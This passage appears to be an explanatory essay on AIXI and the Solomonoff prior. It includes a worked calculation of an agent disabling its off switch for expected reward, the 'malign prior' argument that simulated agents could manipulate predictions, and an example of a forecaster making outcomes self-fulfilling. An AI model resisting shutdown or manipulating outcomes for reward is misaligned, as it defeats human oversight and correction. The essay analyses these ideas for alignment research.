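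Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, classifies AIXI as "simp-maxed", short for simplicity-maximised. Other approaches maximise resources, like the scaling of language models, or the "weakness" of constraints, which he favours. Bennett introduces these categories by asking what makes a good hypothesis, and he describes simp-maxing as the assumption that the simplest models make the most accurate predictions. He adds that AIXI can then choose the best possible actions based on those predictions. On this reading, the label correctly describes how AIXI forms its beliefs, although taken alone it suggests that AIXI tries to maximise simplicity.

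Bennett is less accurate about details. He says AIXI decides from "the most compressed representations of its history", which replaces the weighted average with the shortest programs. He also describes Legg-Hutter intelligence as a check on whether an agent learns one of the simplest models, but that score depends on the reward the agent earns. His introduction defines it correctly.

Bennett's main objection to AIXI also concerns the prior. He argues that complexity is a property of a description's form and depends on what interprets the description, so it need not have any bearing on reality. He would instead select the weakest hypothesis, the one that constrains behaviour least while still meeting the requirements. In his experiments with binary arithmetic, this improved the rate of generalisation by 110–500% over choosing the simplest hypothesis. If weakness is the better guide, AIXI weights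 hypotheses wrongly, but an agent that used Bennett's weights could still maximise the same reward. Bennett might reject this separation of prior and goal, because he treats the purpose of a system as what it does and thinks a body already implies a set of goals.

*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) applies simplicity to the agent's policy instead. It very roughly describes AIXItl, Hutter's bounded version of AIXI, as a search for the shortest program that maximises expected reward. In AIXItl, l is only an upper limit on program length. Among policies within that limit, the agent looks for the one with the highest value it can prove, and shorter policies have no advantage.

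An agent can have compression as a real goal. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for compression progress, the number of bits it saves on storing its history when it improves its compressor:

reward = C(old compressor, h) − C(new compressor, h)

C is the compressed length of the history h. If the history took 1,000 bits before the agent learned something and takes 700 afterwards, the reward is 300. This agent would soon stop watching the blank wall, which it can already compress, and the broken screen, which it never can. It would earn the most reward from a pattern it was just beginning to work out. Rewarding the agent for a short history, rather than for progress, would make it return to the wall. AIXI would pursue either quantity if someone fed it into the reward channel, with the same prior in both cases.

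### Simple goals and harmless goals

AIXI's prior favours simple reward functions, so one might infer that AIXI will end up with a simple goal, and hope that a simple goal is harmless.

AIXI's simplicity prior does not give it a goal of seeking simplicity. The prior's weights describe how the environment might give out reward, and evidence can correct them without changing the goal. Favouring simple goals would not protect what people care about either, because "maximise the sum of these numbers" is about as short as a goal can be, while a goal that made exceptions for everything people care about would be very long. A short definition also does not limit the behaviour that results. Hutter argues that most traits of intelligence can emerge from his one-line equation.

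Wyeth and Hutter think AIXI would seek power for the sake of reward, and they cite a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne in support. A small calculation shows how this incentive arises. Suppose the orchard robot could work for 1,000 steps and earn a reward of 1 for each, but its owner has a 1% chance of switching it off at every step. Its expected total is then about 99. If it first spends five steps disabling the switch, it has a 95% chance of succeeding before it is switched off. It can then work undisturbed for the remaining 995 steps, so its expected total is about 946.

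The robot should look for the switch and disable it whenever it thinks the switch is more than about 0.6% likely to exist, because disabling it gains about 847, while searching for a switch that doesn't exist wastes only five steps. The robot doesn't need to dislike being switched off, and the result is the same if fruit gives a reward of 2 instead of 1. The prior matters only through the probability that the switch exists. If there were just two candidate programs, one with the switch and one without, the robot would still look for the switch if the program with it were seven bits longer. If that program were eight bits longer, the robot would pick fruit instead.

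A strong enough preference for short programs can thus make AIXI harmless in a particular case, by making it overlook an opportunity. It can also make AIXI harmful, if the shorter program is the one in which seizing the reward button yields more reward.

### Agents inside short programs

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, argued in a 2016 blog post that Solomonoff's prior is "malign". He meant that some of the short programs in the mixture may simulate universes whose inhabitants try to steer the predictions of anyone who uses the prior. Mark Xu gives a longer version of the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

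It depends on the prior counting a program's length and ignoring its running time. Suppose someone wants to predict what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the entire universe from its beginning and reads off the typing. The second program may well be shorter, because the initial state of the universe could be easier to describe than a room. A third simulates a different universe, in which somebody has a reason to simulate ours, and reads off the typing from that simulation.

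Xu uses an invented programming language to explain why such a detour could be the shortest route. The language is Python, except that a programmer must type every character ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost anything in the new language is to type exec once and put ordinary Python inside the quotation marks. If the new language had a safety feature that Python lacks, nearly all its shortest programs would bypass that feature.

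A universe with inhabitants might need very little code. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, can support rich behaviour. Xu guesses that its rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a way of reading off the output would take about 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000, but he estimates that the observations leading up to an important decision contain at least a million bytes. The inhabitants could also concentrate on the cases they care about. If they considered only one universe in a million to a billion, and one decision in a thousand, they could increase their weight on those decisions by a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, which is equivalent to shortening the program by 30 to 40 bits. All these figures are guesses, and the one for the starting pattern is especially bold.

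Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then start to cheat without the cheating being written into it. The program's inhabitants evolve from the initial state, work out for themselves that influence requires accuracy, and predict well until a decision matters to them. This is Xu's reply to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that simply predicts correctly. The reply also weakens the defence against the dogmatic prior. That defence relied on the extra bits a program needs to spell out a threat, but a program need not contain a threat that its simulated agents devise.

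Inside AIXI, the manipulation would work through predictions of reward. Suppose all the surviving programs predict a value of 0.4 for action A. For action B, the unmanipulated programs predict a value of 1, while the manipulated ones predict a reward of 0 for ever. AIXI avoids B only if the manipulated programs have more than 60% of the weight. If the unmanipulated programs instead predict 0.41 for B, about 2.4% is enough. Rewards cannot fall below 0, so the simulators cannot make up for a tiny share of the weight by threatening a far worse outcome. Once AIXI takes A, it receives no percept that contradicts the threat, as in the dogmatic case.

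AIXI still compares expected total rewards when simulators manipulate it. They influence its actions by making it expect the wrong totals, and it does not come to share their aims. One commenter on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) notes that an agent with such a prior treats malign hypotheses as "just beliefs about the way the world is". Another commenter had hoped that a better decision theory would let the agent refuse to cooperate with its manipulators. But any decision theory needs a model of the situation, and the agent gets its model from the prior.

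Manipulating an agent's beliefs comes closer to changing its goal when the goal refers to the causes of what the agent perceives. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* considers an AI that tries to do what its programmers really want and identifies the programmers as the cause of certain keystrokes. If the AI came to believe that it was in a simulation and that somebody else was causing the keystrokes, it would serve them instead. A version of AIXI with a utility function over the world would have the same weakness, but AIXI itself counts a reward without having to work out where it came from.

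Wyeth originally rejected Christiano's argument. He thought that Solomonoff's prior handled evidence correctly, so if it gave real weight to the possibility of living in a simulation, people should too, and there was no attack. He partly changed his mind after discussions at a conference on agent foundations, because Solomonoff's predictor does not include an assumption that it runs on a computer. Under the prior, its data could come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust.

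This affects the comparison of lengths. Wyeth calls the predictor's universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria. Following a comment by Wei Dai, the shortest programs for the two explanations contain roughly these parts:

- An honest program needs the laws of physics, Predictoria's initial conditions and the location of the predictor.
- A manipulated program needs the laws of physics, Adversaria's initial conditions and the location of the right simulation.

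The honest program has to single out a robot's sensors from everything else in the universe. Adversaria would simulate only beings that make decisions worth influencing, so the manipulated program would have a shorter list to choose from. As an invented example, if the shorter list saved 40 bits and Adversaria's initial conditions took 30 more bits than Predictoria's, the manipulated program would be 10 bits shorter than the honest one and have about a thousand times its weight. Wyeth does not know which program is actually shorter.

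Wyeth still has many doubts. Adversaria must be simple, yet evolve intelligent life fairly quickly, since a very late moment in its history could take many bits to specify. Its inhabitants, the simulators, must have spare computing power and care a great deal about other universes. They would also lose influence over time, because they have to intervene at moments that are simple to describe, and these become rare. Fewer than 1,024 of the first million steps can have a description shorter than ten bits. AIXI also removes any program that predicts an intervention that doesn't happen. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

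In a comment on the Arbital page, Christiano points out that AIXI can't become almost perfectly certain that it is in a simulation, because its mixture includes predictors that rule this out, some of them quite simple. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* holds that the argument for malignity doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction and can be replaced by a more general one. If so, changing AIXI's prior to some other sensible one might not remove the problem. No one has proved either side's case, and most of the disagreement is about how many bits it takes to describe things that no one knows how to describe.

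### Empowerment in Self-AIXI

Hayashi and Takahashi's main claim is that AIXI maximises empowerment. An agent's empowerment is the greatest amount of information its actions can carry about what happens next. On open ground, where four moves lead to four different places, the orchard robot has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment over one step. At the bottom of a pit, where every move leaves it in the same place, it has none. Agents with high empowerment have many options, so Hayashi and Takahashi connect empowerment with power-seeking.

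Their argument uses Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. AIXI searches through all possible futures. Self-AIXI instead predicts its own behaviour with a mixture of policies, ζ, which it updates by Bayes' rule after each action. It takes the action that looks best if it continues to behave as ζ predicts. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term for the divergence between ζ and the optimal policy π*, multiplied by a constant λ. Setting λ = 0 gives the original Self-AIXI.

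They assume that the true environment has a positive prior weight, that the agent has unlimited computing power and memory, and that it can tractably approximate empowerment. The convergence result they build on also needs the optimal policy to be among the agent's candidates. Under these conditions, the divergence between ζ and π* tends to zero. They then use an approximation called variational empowerment, which in their derivation comes to

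variational empowerment = empowerment − divergence of ζ from π*

As the divergence shrinks, the left-hand side grows, and they conclude that the agent maximises empowerment. But the divergence measures how badly Self-AIXI predicts its own best behaviour. Removing it brings the approximation up to the true figure and leaves the true figure where it was. With an initial divergence of 0.5 bits, the robot's numbers would be:

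| Situation | Empowerment | Variational empowerment before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | 2 bits |
| Pit | 0 bits | −0.5 bits | 0 bits |

Learning raises the variational figure by half a bit in either place. It gives the robot no reason to climb out of the pit.

The derivation has other problems. Empowerment is a maximum over all the ways an agent could choose its actions, but Hayashi and Takahashi use the optimal policy instead of taking that maximum. In a deterministic environment, an optimal policy that always walks to the same tree carries no information, however many other trees it could have walked to. The added term also requires π*, which the agent doesn't know. The term's sign is inconsistent too. In the main text λ is positive, and the rule subtracts λ ln(π*(a)/ζ(a)) from the value of an action. If π* gives an action probability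 0.9, ζ gives it 0.5 and λ is 0.1, the rule subtracts about 0.06 from the value of an action it should encourage. The appendix at one point makes λ negative, which would correct this.

A choice in which reward and empowerment conflict tests the claim directly. Suppose a robot can enter a room with eight doors, each leading to a different place with a reward of 0.5, or a corridor that leads to one place with a reward of 0.6. The room offers 3 bits of empowerment and the corridor offers none, but AIXI takes the corridor because its reward is higher.

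Hayashi and Takahashi imagine two regions with the same short-term reward. They suggest that an agent interested only in external reward might be indifferent between them, while an empowered agent would choose the region that gives it more control. AIXI also counts later rewards, so it would often choose the same region, because having more options tends to be useful. It would have no preference if the expected totals were exactly equal. The result therefore concerns a by-product of learning and seeking reward, since Self-AIXI's predictions of itself improve as it learns, and a reward-maximiser will often gather options on the way to reward. A designer could make empowerment part of the goal by adding a bonus for it, but that would create a different agent. Hayashi and Takahashi propose tuning such terms so that external reward eventually dominates.

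### A predictor has nothing to maximise

Removing the reward sum and the search for the best action from AIXI leaves Solomonoff's predictor, which takes the symbols so far and returns probabilities for the next one. No step of the calculation ranks one continuation as better than another.

Solomonoff's predictor is the ideal form of next-token prediction. Wyeth and Hutter contrast this training task with AIXI's pursuit of reward. A system that developers also train with reinforcement learning is no longer a pure predictor.

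People judge Solomonoff's predictor by its errors, but it doesn't choose its forecasts to minimise them. This matters when a forecast affects the outcome. Suppose that a published forecast of a bank run comes true 90% of the time, because frightened customers withdraw their money, and a forecast of no run comes true 60% of the time. An AIXI that received a reward of 1 for each correct forecast would predict a run, because its expected reward would be 0.9 rather than 0.6. It would make the world more predictable in order to earn more reward. Solomonoff's predictor would report whatever probability the programs consistent with its observations give, without considering the report's effects, even if a different report would have turned out to be more accurate.

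If Christiano is right, though, some of the programs inside the mixture contain agents, which may have aims of their own. Commenters on Wyeth's post disagree about whether the limits on prediction errors rule out such programs. The limits cap the total error but don't restrict when errors occur, so a program could predict correctly for years and then deliberately err at a step where it matters. One commenter offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining why the limits exclude such programs.
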